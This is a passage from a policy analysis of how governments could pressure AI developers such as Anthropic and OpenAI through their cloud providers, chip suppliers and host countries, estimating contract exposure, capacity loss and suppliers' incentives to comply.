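Fines under that law can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. Amazon's sales in 2025 were about $717 billion, so a 10% fine would be about $72 billion. With the invented values above, a provider threatened with a fine that large would drop the developer worldwide if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 15%. The EU is one of the few governments whose fines are large enough to threaten training abroad. But the Commission can't lawfully use a competition law to fine Amazon for renting machines to an unsafe developer. Doing so would be pretext in Bambauer's sense, and Amazon could challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

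The competition and data laws would make a cut-off less damaging. Under the Data Act, a customer can leave its cloud provider with at most two months' notice and should normally be able to finish moving within another 30 days. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for the switch. The act also requires them to protect non-personal data in the EU from unlawful access by foreign governments. A developer would still have to find another provider with enough spare chips.

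European regulators have already used intermediaries against one AI developer. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU office, to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so in June 2025 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The companies had to consider her report but could reject it. The same procedure applies to companies that host data, including cloud providers. Kraakman's argument for gatekeepers is stronger here than it was against Anthropic, because Kamp was acting on an alleged violation of law and had no practical way to fine the developer.

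If the EU acted against an American model, the main drawback for the EU would be the harm to European businesses that use it. The US government might also retaliate. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

### China

Chinese officials have put pressure on Nvidia by telling Chinese companies not to buy from it, rather than by ordering it to stop supplying a customer. They published few of these instructions, which are known mostly from reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*.

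| Date | Who acted | Reported instruction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Several agencies | Avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially in government work |
| September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China |
| November 2025 | Central government, in guidance to state-funded data centers | Use only Chinese AI chips, and remove foreign ones from sites less than 30% complete |
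| Mid-January 2026 | Customs officials | Do not let Nvidia's H200 into the country |
| Late January 2026 | Central government | Some large internet companies may import several hundred thousand H200s |

The late-January approvals show that Chinese officials were rationing Nvidia's chips rather than banning them outright. They wanted demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but didn't want the country's best developers to fall behind. By late February, Nvidia had booked no revenue from H200 sales in China and said it didn't know whether any of the chips would be allowed into the country.

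Developers complied at home and looked for Nvidia chips abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. In November the newspaper reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers, where they could still use Nvidia chips. The American rule of November 2026 now restricts this kind of rental.

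China's leverage over Nvidia came from the company's future sales there. Nvidia had earned about $17 billion in China in its 2025 fiscal year, but American export controls had already cut off much of that market, leaving Beijing less to take away. China's market regulator also said in September 2025 that Nvidia had violated antitrust law in connection with an earlier acquisition, and Chinese law allows fines of up to 10% of a year's sales. The policy left Chinese developers with slower chips and cost local governments money. Some of these governments cut data centers' power bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

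The Chinese government has a firmer hold on cloud providers. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the state-owned telephone companies run the country's largest clouds. Amazon and Microsoft offer theirs through Chinese companies that hold the licenses, and Amazon sold equipment from its Beijing operation to its local partner in 2017. An official who wanted a customer cut off would therefore be dealing with a Chinese company, and the machines would be in China.

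China's 2023 rules on generative AI require the Cyberspace Administration to have "relevant institutions" take technical measures against foreign AI services that break Chinese rules. This explicitly allows the government to act through intermediaries, but it covers only service to people in China. It gives Beijing little leverage over American frontier developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. The government can order Chinese developers directly, so it rarely needs to go through their cloud providers.

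### Countries that host data centers

A data center depends on its host country for land, a grid connection and a building permit. The government can refuse any of these, and in principle it can cut the power later. ORF Middle East (2026) puts the continuous power use of hyperscale sites at more than 10 megawatts, with some above 200, as much as a medium-sized city.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who mapped where public clouds keep their AI chips, argue that states that host compute are probably better placed to impose rules on AI systems than states that don't. They distinguish countries with chips suited to training from countries whose older chips are mainly suited to running finished models. Only a country in the first group could interrupt a frontier training run.

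In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to allow up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips into the country each year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the UAE can withhold money as well as land and power.

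The publicly described terms mostly restrict the UAE. American companies are to run the data centers, and the UAE promised to invest in American data centers at least as large and to align its security rules with American ones. Chip exports still need American licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. No publicly known term gives the UAE a say in what an American tenant trains or whom it serves.

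A Saudi draft law of April 2025 would let data centers in the country operate under the law of a foreign customer's home country, rather like embassies. Such an arrangement attracts cautious customers, but the host gives up some of the control it would otherwise gain from hosting. These terms support the view in Ereli's *The Compute Hierarchy* (2026) that the path for middle powers is narrowing.

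The economist Raymond Vernon observed in the 1970s that foreign investors lose bargaining power once they have sunk money into a mine or factory, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. It applies less to the chips in Abu Dhabi's data centers than to the buildings, because chips become outdated within several years and the next generation needs new American licenses. If the UAE seized a data center, it would be left with aging hardware, and other investors would hesitate to come.

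Host governments have more often used the milder power of refusing new sites. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 to save land and electricity, and resumed with limits in 2022. Many developers built across the border in Malaysia instead, which shows how easily companies can move a planned data center. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin for similar reasons. Neither restriction was meant to discipline an AI company.

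An existing service can move to other data centers if they have capacity. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain, and Amazon advised affected customers to shift their work to other regions. If a host government cut power to a data center, the provider would probably give customers the same advice. Users in that country might soon be able to use the service from data centers abroad, unless the government also blocked it on local networks.

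A host with a 200-megawatt site might interrupt training capacity equal to roughly 250,000 H100s, or about 1.25% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total in May. This assumes that each chip and its share of cooling and networking need 2 kilowatts, so that the site holds 100,000 chips, and that each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s. That is enough capacity for a very large training run. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a developer that keeps copies elsewhere would lose only the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to find another 100,000 chips.

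## What a developer would lose if a supplier withdrew, as of late 2026

A developer that loses one data center can usually move to its cloud provider's other sites, but not if the provider itself withdraws. Previously, outsiders had to guess how much compute a developer got from each supplier, because the contracts were secret. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to disclose many of its contract terms in the fall of 2026 to sell shares to the public.

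### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26 and amended it several times before its shares began trading in November. On November 2, it raised its minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, as Rijo reported. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums for all three large cloud providers and averages them over the life of each contract.

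| Cloud provider | Minimum spending | Period | Share of the three-cloud total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | 43.9% | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | 39.8% | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | 16.3% | $6.7 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | 100% | About $34 billion |

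Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. These terms tie Anthropic to its suppliers, but the minimum payments don't oblige the suppliers to stay.

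The three clouds account for less than a third of Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic has also committed $125.2 billion to five-year chip leases, partly on credit from Broadcom, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. Its commitments totaled $895.4 billion on November 2. An amendment of November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, half of it due by the end of 2030 and the rest as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17. The figures for individual clouds are from November 2.

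About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total, or 24%, was conditional or open to termination. For example, Lambda, which rents out AI data centers, loses $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment if it can't secure a lease on its facility, and Nscale, a similar company, has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, so most of it is for later capacity, which couldn't replace a supplier that withdrew in the next few months.

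### Why committed dollars don't measure capacity

If Google withdrew, Anthropic could lose more or less than 44% of its compute, which is Google's share of the three-cloud total. The contracts run for different lengths of time, and on yearly averages Google's share rises to 48% while Amazon's falls to 32%. Microsoft's minimum only began to apply in November 2026, so its 16% share doesn't measure what Microsoft was supplying that summer. Anthropic may also spend well above the minimum with one provider and barely reach it with another. A dollar buys more compute on some chips than on others, and more under a long contract than a short one.

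The three-cloud total excludes SpaceX. Once SpaceX has delivered all its capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37.2 billion a year. That is more than the average yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

SpaceX may already have been Anthropic's largest supplier by cost in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute that quarter, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments. SpaceX reported that an unnamed customer paid it about $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. The amounts are consistent with that, though neither company's filings confirm it.

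### SpaceX's notice period and Musk's condition

SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, competes with Anthropic through its Grok models. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces how the terms changed. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, and after three months either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The October terms kept the 90 days' notice but prevented either side from canceling one agreement until January 2027 and the other until March 2027. SpaceX could therefore leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May.

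SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could "easily" give the capacity to other customers if its agreements with Anthropic ended. It had a reason to play down Anthropic's importance, because it was explaining why it didn't have to publish the contracts, and a company that depended heavily on them might have had to. Still, the claim is plausible while chips are scarce. If SpaceX could find a new tenant at the same price within a month, dropping Anthropic would cost it about $3.1 billion in rent. That is small next to a contract worth up to $120.5 billion, so SpaceX is easier to press than the size of the contract suggests. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite services to the US government, which gives officials plenty to offer or withhold.

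Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Claude engaged in "actions that harm humanity". That wording could cover almost anything a critic might blame on a frontier model. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, points out that the formal announcement included no such condition, and that it is unclear whether the contract does. Gene Munster, an investor, put the chance of the deal surviving two years at 80%, and said that the provision mattered less than the person running it.

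The condition about harm to humanity would matter most if SpaceX wanted its machines back before the spring of 2027, or within days rather than months. Otherwise, SpaceX could leave on 90 days' notice without having to prove any harm.

### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI has depended more heavily on Microsoft than Anthropic now seems to depend on any one supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, and about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is roughly the cost of serving customers. OpenAI was already diversifying by then. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over about five years. OpenAI committed to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft in October and $38 billion with Amazon in November, and it added $100 billion to the Amazon contract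 in February 2026. Oracle accounts for about 44% of the total from those four commitments, Microsoft for 36% and Amazon for 20%.

Like Anthropic's figures, these are a poor measure of present capacity, because Oracle had not yet built most of the capacity it had sold. It was borrowing heavily to build it.

OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips, which nearly every cloud provider rents out. It could therefore move a model between providers with less rewriting of code than Anthropic, whose models also run on chips that Amazon and Google design. But OpenAI would suffer more than Anthropic if Nvidia stopped supplying chips.

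### A withdrawal step by step

If a cloud provider closed a developer's account without notice, as it might under a government order that takes effect immediately, users would notice within minutes. Their requests would fail until the developer's software sent them to machines elsewhere, which would then be overloaded. The developer could slow its answers, lower each customer's usage limit, or give free users a smaller model.

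None of this works unless the developer has a copy of the model outside the closed account. Copying the model is easy because even one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up only a terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection can carry that in about 13 minutes. Customers' files and past conversations are harder to duplicate because they change all day.

Training on the lost machines also stops. The developer can resume from its last saved copy of the model, but it needs a large cluster of connected chips, and its other clusters are probably busy. If a run had 45 days left and the only free cluster were 40% as powerful as the lost one, the rest would take about 112 days, and the new model would come out more than two months late.

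The developer may also lose a sales channel. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock pays for it on its Amazon bill, under an existing contract and after a completed security review. If Amazon removed Claude, the bank would need a new contract and security review to buy it from Anthropic or another seller, and its own rules might forbid sending data outside Amazon's cloud. Switching to a competitor's model on Bedrock would be much easier.

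Kahn reported that businesses that pay by usage brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than two months' worth at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has tried to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

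If a supplier withdrew, some of the developer's software would become useless, at least for a while. Engineers write the most demanding parts of a model's code separately for each type of chip. Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's processors, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Amazon's cloud is the main source of Trainium chips, so if Amazon withdrew, Anthropic would have little use for its Trainium code. The Nvidia chips that Microsoft and SpaceX rent out are easier to find elsewhere.

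Even a developer with working code for every chip has to be careful when moving work between them. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some of Claude's poor answers to a hidden fault in the software that prepares programs for TPUs. The fault sometimes caused a model to miss the most likely next word, and engineers took weeks to find it. Engineers would have less time to look for such faults if a supplier's withdrawal forced them to move half their traffic.

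Finding replacement capacity takes longest. Anthropic normally buys compute more than a year ahead, but its agreement with SpaceX shows that a developer can sometimes find a large amount within weeks. That was possible because Colossus 1 already existed and Grok had too few users to fill it. At the June price, renting 100,000 such chips would cost about $385 million a month. Anthropic can afford that. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then raised most of the $81.3 billion reported for its share sale in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The difficulty would be finding another company with that many idle chips.

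### How much service would remain

Anthropic's third-quarter figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose one supplier had provided all $5.0 billion of the short-term compute and then withdrew. Anthropic would lose 51% of its compute by cost, but a smaller share of its capacity, because short-term compute costs more than long-term compute. The company hasn't disclosed how much more. If short-term compute cost 1.5 times as much per unit, the share of capacity lost would be

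(5.0 ÷ 1.5) ÷ (5.0 ÷ 1.5 + 4.86) = 3.33 ÷ 8.19, or about 41%.

Serving customers takes less than half of Anthropic's compute. According to Kahn, serving them cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Zinner puts all compute and infrastructure costs in that period at 55% of the $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Serving customers therefore accounted for about 27% of those costs, and training, research and other work accounted for the remaining 73%. The table starts with 100 units of capacity and assumes that Anthropic meets its customers' needs before using capacity for anything else.

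| Price of short-term compute, relative to long-term | Capacity lost | Capacity left | Left for research and other work, after serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 51 | 49 | 22 |
| 1.5 times | 41 | 59 | 32 |
| Twice | 34 | 66 | 39 |

In the middle row, Anthropic could keep serving every customer, but its capacity for research and other work would fall from 73 units to 32, a cut of 56%. If it spread the loss evenly across all its work, it could handle only 59% of its customers' requests. A developer whose paying customers can leave at any time would probably cut research first, so the withdrawal would hurt its future models more than its current service.

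Actual service would be worse than the table suggests. The 27% is an average over six months, and customers use Claude more during working hours. The share probably also rose over the summer, since Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand is high. If customers needed 60 units at the busiest hour, the 59 left in the middle row would no longer be enough. Some research machines may also be poorly suited to serving users.

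### Developers' defenses

Morningstar thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it uses several clouds. But this helps only if the remaining suppliers have spare machines. If a developer split its work equally among four suppliers and lost one, each of the other three would have to do a third more work to keep everything running. Adding a 10% reserve of idle machines would have cost Anthropic nearly $1 billion in the third quarter.

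Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. That makes bankruptcy less likely but leaves less spare capacity if demand is strong and a supplier withdraws. In practice, the machines used for research are the reserve. Using several American clouds also doesn't protect a developer from an order that covers all of them, as Hegseth's did.

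Owning its data centers, as Google does, would protect a developer from its cloud providers. Anthropic is taking a partial step toward this with a program called Anthropic Direct. Forlini explains that partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic would then depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which it warns could put their own needs first or learn about its plans from what it buys. But it would still have landlords, lenders and power companies, and a government could put pressure on any of them.

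Contracts can slow a withdrawal. A long notice period gives the developer time to move, and a clause could require the provider to ignore informal requests from officials or at least report them to the developer. But a contract can't override a lawful order, and the usual terms favor the provider. For years, Amazon's standard customer agreement has let the company end service immediately to comply with the law or a government body's request. Anthropic presumably negotiated better terms, but a small developer might have to accept the standard ones.

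A developer that sues after losing its compute needs a ruling within days. Anthropic got its injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after suing, which is fast for a court, and it could wait that long because it kept its compute throughout. Parler sued Amazon in 2021, the day after Amazon stopped hosting it, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Ten days later a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, noting that the agreement let Amazon immediately suspend a customer that had broken the rules. Litigation therefore works best against a government that has only threatened a supplier, or whose order the supplier hasn't yet carried out.

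### Losing compute and losing an app store

The earlier cases of ICEBlock and TikTok make it possible to compare the two kinds of loss.

| | Removal from an app store | Loss of a compute supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | New downloads stop at once, but existing users leave slowly | All work on that supplier's machines stops at once, unless there is a notice period |
| Completeness | Existing copies usually keep working | Total with one supplier, partial with several |
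| Reversibility | The store can relist the app within hours | The supplier may have rented the machines to someone else |
| Substitutes | A website, or Android's other ways of installing software | Other cloud providers, if they have free machines and the developer's code runs on them |

A cloud provider has more power over a frontier developer than an app store does. Anthropic could lose its phone apps and keep most of its revenue, because businesses send requests to Claude over the network without going through an app store. An app store has more power than a cloud provider over a small developer with only an iPhone app, such as the developer of ICEBlock.

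The damage depends heavily on how many suppliers the developer has. One that rents everything from a single cloud provider would go offline, as Parler did. Anthropic would probably stay online after losing any one supplier, but with stricter limits for users and much less research.

An app store can also reverse its decision more easily than a compute supplier can. TikTok's American users were still there when Apple and Google restored the app. But only one customer can use a machine at a time. If SpaceX dropped Anthropic, gave the chips to another developer on a one-year contract and then changed its mind, Anthropic might have to wait for that contract to end.

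## Who bargains with the state when a few firms own the compute

A developer that loses a large supplier has few alternatives, because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. All five companies are American, and most of the chips are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

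These estimates reflect control of the chips more than legal title. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership informally, and outside investors own part of some data centers. It counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud provider as the provider's. This makes the estimates useful for judging who could cut a developer off, because the company running the machines can switch them off.

### Owners, renters and companies in between

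Who owns the compute largely determines whom a government has to deal with. The usage estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | Whose machines | Who faces the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | OpenAI and its suppliers |
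| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly rented, then mainly from Amazon and Google | Anthropic and its suppliers |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's, some rented | Meta |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | Mostly SpaceX's | SpaceX |

The ranges are wide. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, may have used anything from 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI's lead is uncertain.

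Some developers are moving toward a position between owning their compute and renting it from cloud providers. Meta owns a huge amount of computing capacity but has also agreed to rent from Google and CoreWeave, a specialized cloud provider. Anthropic is reducing its reliance on its cloud providers by leasing chips to put in buildings they don't run.

A developer that owns its compute bargains with the state for itself, and no supplier can switch off its existing machines. But it usually has other businesses that officials can threaten. The US Justice Department has won monopoly cases against Google over search and advertising technology, and a dispute about a Gemini model could become linked to either case. Google's executives would have to weigh that model against the company's other businesses. SpaceX is similarly exposed through its rocket launches for the government.

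When a developer rents its compute, officials can also negotiate with the supplier without the developer present. The supplier has its own business with the government, such as export licenses, power for new data centers, or the monopoly suit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Amazon in 2023. It might accept officials' demands about a customer in return for something it values more. No public evidence shows that a cloud provider has made such a trade, but a developer would struggle to find out if one had.

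Cloud providers also have many other customers. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that world compute was 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026. If it was growing 2.5-fold a year, the total in December 2025 was about 14 million, so the five used less than half. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would make it harder for suppliers to replace a developer they had dropped.

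### Two claims about concentration

One argument is that concentration helps the state because officials need to persuade only a few companies, each with contracts, licenses and lawsuits that officials can influence. The WikiLeaks case supports this, since the site easily replaced its web hosts but not the few payment companies that dropped it.

The opposing claim is that concentration protects developers, because a company as large as Amazon can refuse government demands and may own a large stake in the developer. None of Anthropic's cloud providers is known to have reduced its compute in March 2026, which supports this claim. But this was an easy test, because no statute authorized the defense secretary's ban and a court blocked it within four weeks.

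In the first section's model, a supplier drops a developer when *pP* > *V* + *C*. A larger supplier usually has more to lose, so *P* grows with the supplier's size, while *V*, the value of the customer, does not. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's yearly commitment to each supplier with that supplier's revenue. The commitment equals 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Alphabet, but 39% at Broadcom and 63% at SpaceX. At Nscale, a small data-center company, it is about 23 times revenue.

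Based on their contracts alone, the largest suppliers have the least reason to defend Anthropic. A company like Nscale has far more reason to, and it probably sells little to the US government, but it has less money for a long fight. SpaceX has a large contract with Anthropic to protect, but it also has a lot of government business to lose.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% at the IPO, all in nonvoting stock. At the IPO price of $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for shares, although a contractual cap currently limits how many. If it converted them all, its stake would be 23.6%, worth about $289 billion. Amazon's shareholding is worth much more than its ten-year supply contract.

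### Would Amazon give way?

Suppose officials told Amazon to close Anthropic's account or face punishment. Amazon's loss from complying would have three parts.

- **The contract.** Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036. Amazon's cloud division earned about $18 billion in operating profit on $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*. At a margin of 40%, the contract would bring $44 billion in profit. Amazon could rent the machines to others, but Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and a new customer would need time to adapt its code. If Amazon recovered half the profit, it would lose $22 billion.
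- **The shares.** If the cut-off reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth, Amazon would lose about $58 billion on its shares and notes.
- **Lawsuits and nervous customers.** Call this $5 billion, or about 7% of a year's operating profit at the cloud division.

The total is $85 billion. Apart from the contract, the stake and the cloud division's results, these inputs are guesses, so the table below also gives a low and a high case. In the low case, Amazon quickly rents out nine-tenths of the capacity, loses 5% on the $161 billion stake alone, and loses $1 billion in other ways. In the high case, it finds no new customers, loses 40% on its full $289 billion position, and loses $10 billion in other ways.

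The size of the punishment is just as uncertain, because Amazon doesn't publish its sales to the US government. The table's first amount is the full $9 billion of the Pentagon's cloud contract, although Amazon holds only part of it. The next column assumes $10 billion a year in federal sales for ten years at the same 40% margin, or $40 billion in profit. A larger punishment would have to reach Amazon's other businesses, such as through tariffs or an antitrust case. Each percentage is the chance of punishment above which Amazon should drop Anthropic.

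| Amazon's loss if it complies | Punishment of $9 billion | $40 billion | $150 billion | $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, $13.5 billion | Never | 34% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Middle, $85 billion | Never | Never | 57% | 28% |
| High, $170 billion | Never | Never | Never | 57% |

Losing the Pentagon contract wouldn't be enough to move Amazon in any row, and losing all federal sales would be enough only in the low case. In the middle case, officials would need a believable threat against the retail business or the company as a whole.

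The answer depends most on Amazon's shares in Anthropic. Without the $58 billion loss on them, Amazon's cost of complying in the middle case falls to $27 billion, and the threat of a $40 billion punishment works if Amazon thinks the punishment is more than 68% likely. Amazon could disregard the loss, even though it owns the shares, if it expects the government to ruin Anthropic by some other route anyway, because the shares would then fall whether or not Amazon complied. A shareholding therefore gives less protection when the government seems determined.

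Officials could also make a smaller demand, that Amazon remove Claude from Bedrock, where Amazon says more than 100,000 organizations run it. Suppose that removing it cost Amazon $3 billion in fees, 2% of its Anthropic position and $1 billion in other costs, or about $10 billion in total. The $40 billion punishment would then be enough to make Amazon comply if Amazon thought it more than 25% likely.

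An ordinary customer has almost no protection. A startup that spends $50 million a year with Amazon might bring it $200 million in profit over ten years. If Amazon is threatened with a $40 billion loss for keeping that startup, it should drop it once it thinks the chance of punishment is above 0.5%. So the first claim about concentration is right for most AI developers. The second is right for the few in which a supplier has invested tens of billions of dollars, though they could lose their protection if their share price collapsed.

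### One threat or four

Having several suppliers helps a developer much more if the suppliers decide separately. Suppose a developer has four suppliers, each with a 30% chance of giving way to the government. In one version, officials approach them one at a time and their decisions are independent. In the other, a single threat covers all four, and they either all comply or all refuse. The losses are invented, and they rise steeply with each supplier that complies because the remaining suppliers can absorb less and less of the work.

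| Suppliers lost | Developer's loss | Chance if they decide separately | Chance if one threat covers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 24% | 70% |
| One | $10 billion | 41% | 0% |
| Two | $40 billion | 26% | 0% |
| Three | $100 billion | 8% | 0% |
| Four | $250 billion | 1% | 30% |
| Expected loss | | $24 billion | $75 billion |

On average, the developer loses 1.2 suppliers whether they decide separately or together. But it would refuse a concession costing $50 billion if they decide separately and accept it if they decide together. Separate decisions also make it more likely to lose at least one supplier. A developer with many suppliers should therefore expect some trouble more often but disaster less often.

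The suppliers' choices also affect one another. The government runs much of its own computing on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it can punish one of them more easily than all three. In the middle case with a $300 billion punishment, a supplier complies if it sees more than a 28% chance of being punished for refusing. Suppose all four suppliers have that threshold, and each sees a 60% chance of punishment if it refuses alone but a 15% chance if all four refuse. Each will then comply if it expects the others to comply, and refuse if it expects them to refuse. Either outcome can last, because no supplier would do better by changing its decision alone.

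Public statements are valuable because they let companies watch one another. In March 2026, for example, Microsoft and Google gave assurances that they could keep working with Anthropic outside defense. Four companies can watch one another this way much more easily than forty could, though they could also see one another give in.

### Suppliers that gain from a rival's trouble

A company that both owns shares in Anthropic and competes with it may gain more from Anthropic's losses than it loses on its shares. For each dollar of market value Anthropic loses, Google loses 13.4 cents on its shares, so Google still comes out ahead if Gemini picks up business worth more than that to Google. Amazon's break-even point is 14.6 cents, or 23.6 cents if it counts all its notes. SpaceX isn't known to own any of Anthropic, so on this measure it would gain from almost any customer who moved to Grok.

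This comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's supply contracts with Anthropic, which give both companies a reason to keep it going. What each could gain from Anthropic's trouble also depends on whether its own models are good enough to win Anthropic's customers. Epoch AI considers Google's AI lab much more advanced than Amazon's, so Google probably has more to gain.

Amazon may also gain through OpenAI, in which it agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion. Business that moved from Claude to ChatGPT would then partly make up for Amazon's loss. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the large technology companies' stakes in developers as hedges on their own AI work.

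Cloud providers also learn a lot about the AI developers they compete with. Lichtenberg reports that the providers' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's prospectus warns that these arrangements let the providers see its prices and terms. A provider negotiating with the government would know roughly how much of Anthropic's business it could take over.

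### Suppliers that can press the state

Chipmakers can also put pressure on the state. Days after Nvidia's chief executive met Donald Trump in July 2025, the company announced that it would get licenses to sell its H20 chip in China.

Dependence on the cloud providers gives them influence too. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, recounts that Microsoft used staff in China for nearly a decade to support a cloud product that the Defense Department relied on. After journalists exposed this, the department still signed a new AI agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. A supplier that the government can't easily replace can reasonably assign a low probability (*p*) to the government carrying out a threat to end all its federal work. Luitse adds that developers build on the providers' own tools as well as their machines, which makes AI harder for public authorities to evaluate and regulate.

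A developer benefits only if its supplier chooses to use that influence on its behalf. Amazon can ask a cabinet secretary for only so many favors, and it must weigh the needs of a customer whose contract equals 1.5% of its revenue against its own concerns about tariffs, power lines and antitrust cases. The influence can also hurt the developer, as Amazon's warning about Fable 5 probably did.

The suppliers may gain even more bargaining power. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash like those that hit the railroads, unless regulators act first. If a cloud provider bought a struggling developer, the government would have one fewer independent company to bargain with.

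### A duty to serve

Ramzanali wants Congress to regulate cloud computing somewhat like a utility. Cloud providers could not discriminate in access, price or quality among similar customers who sought "lawful and reasonable use" of their services. They would also have to publish their policies on refusing service. American law has imposed comparable duties on railroads since 1887 and on telephone companies since 1934.

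A duty to serve would raise *C*, because a provider that dropped a customer without good reason would face a penalty. In the middle case, an extra $35 billion in expected costs would raise Amazon's total loss to $120 billion. With a $150 billion punishment, its threshold would rise from 57% to 80%. A provider could also tell an official that the law prevents it from dropping the customer, which is easier than refusing outright.

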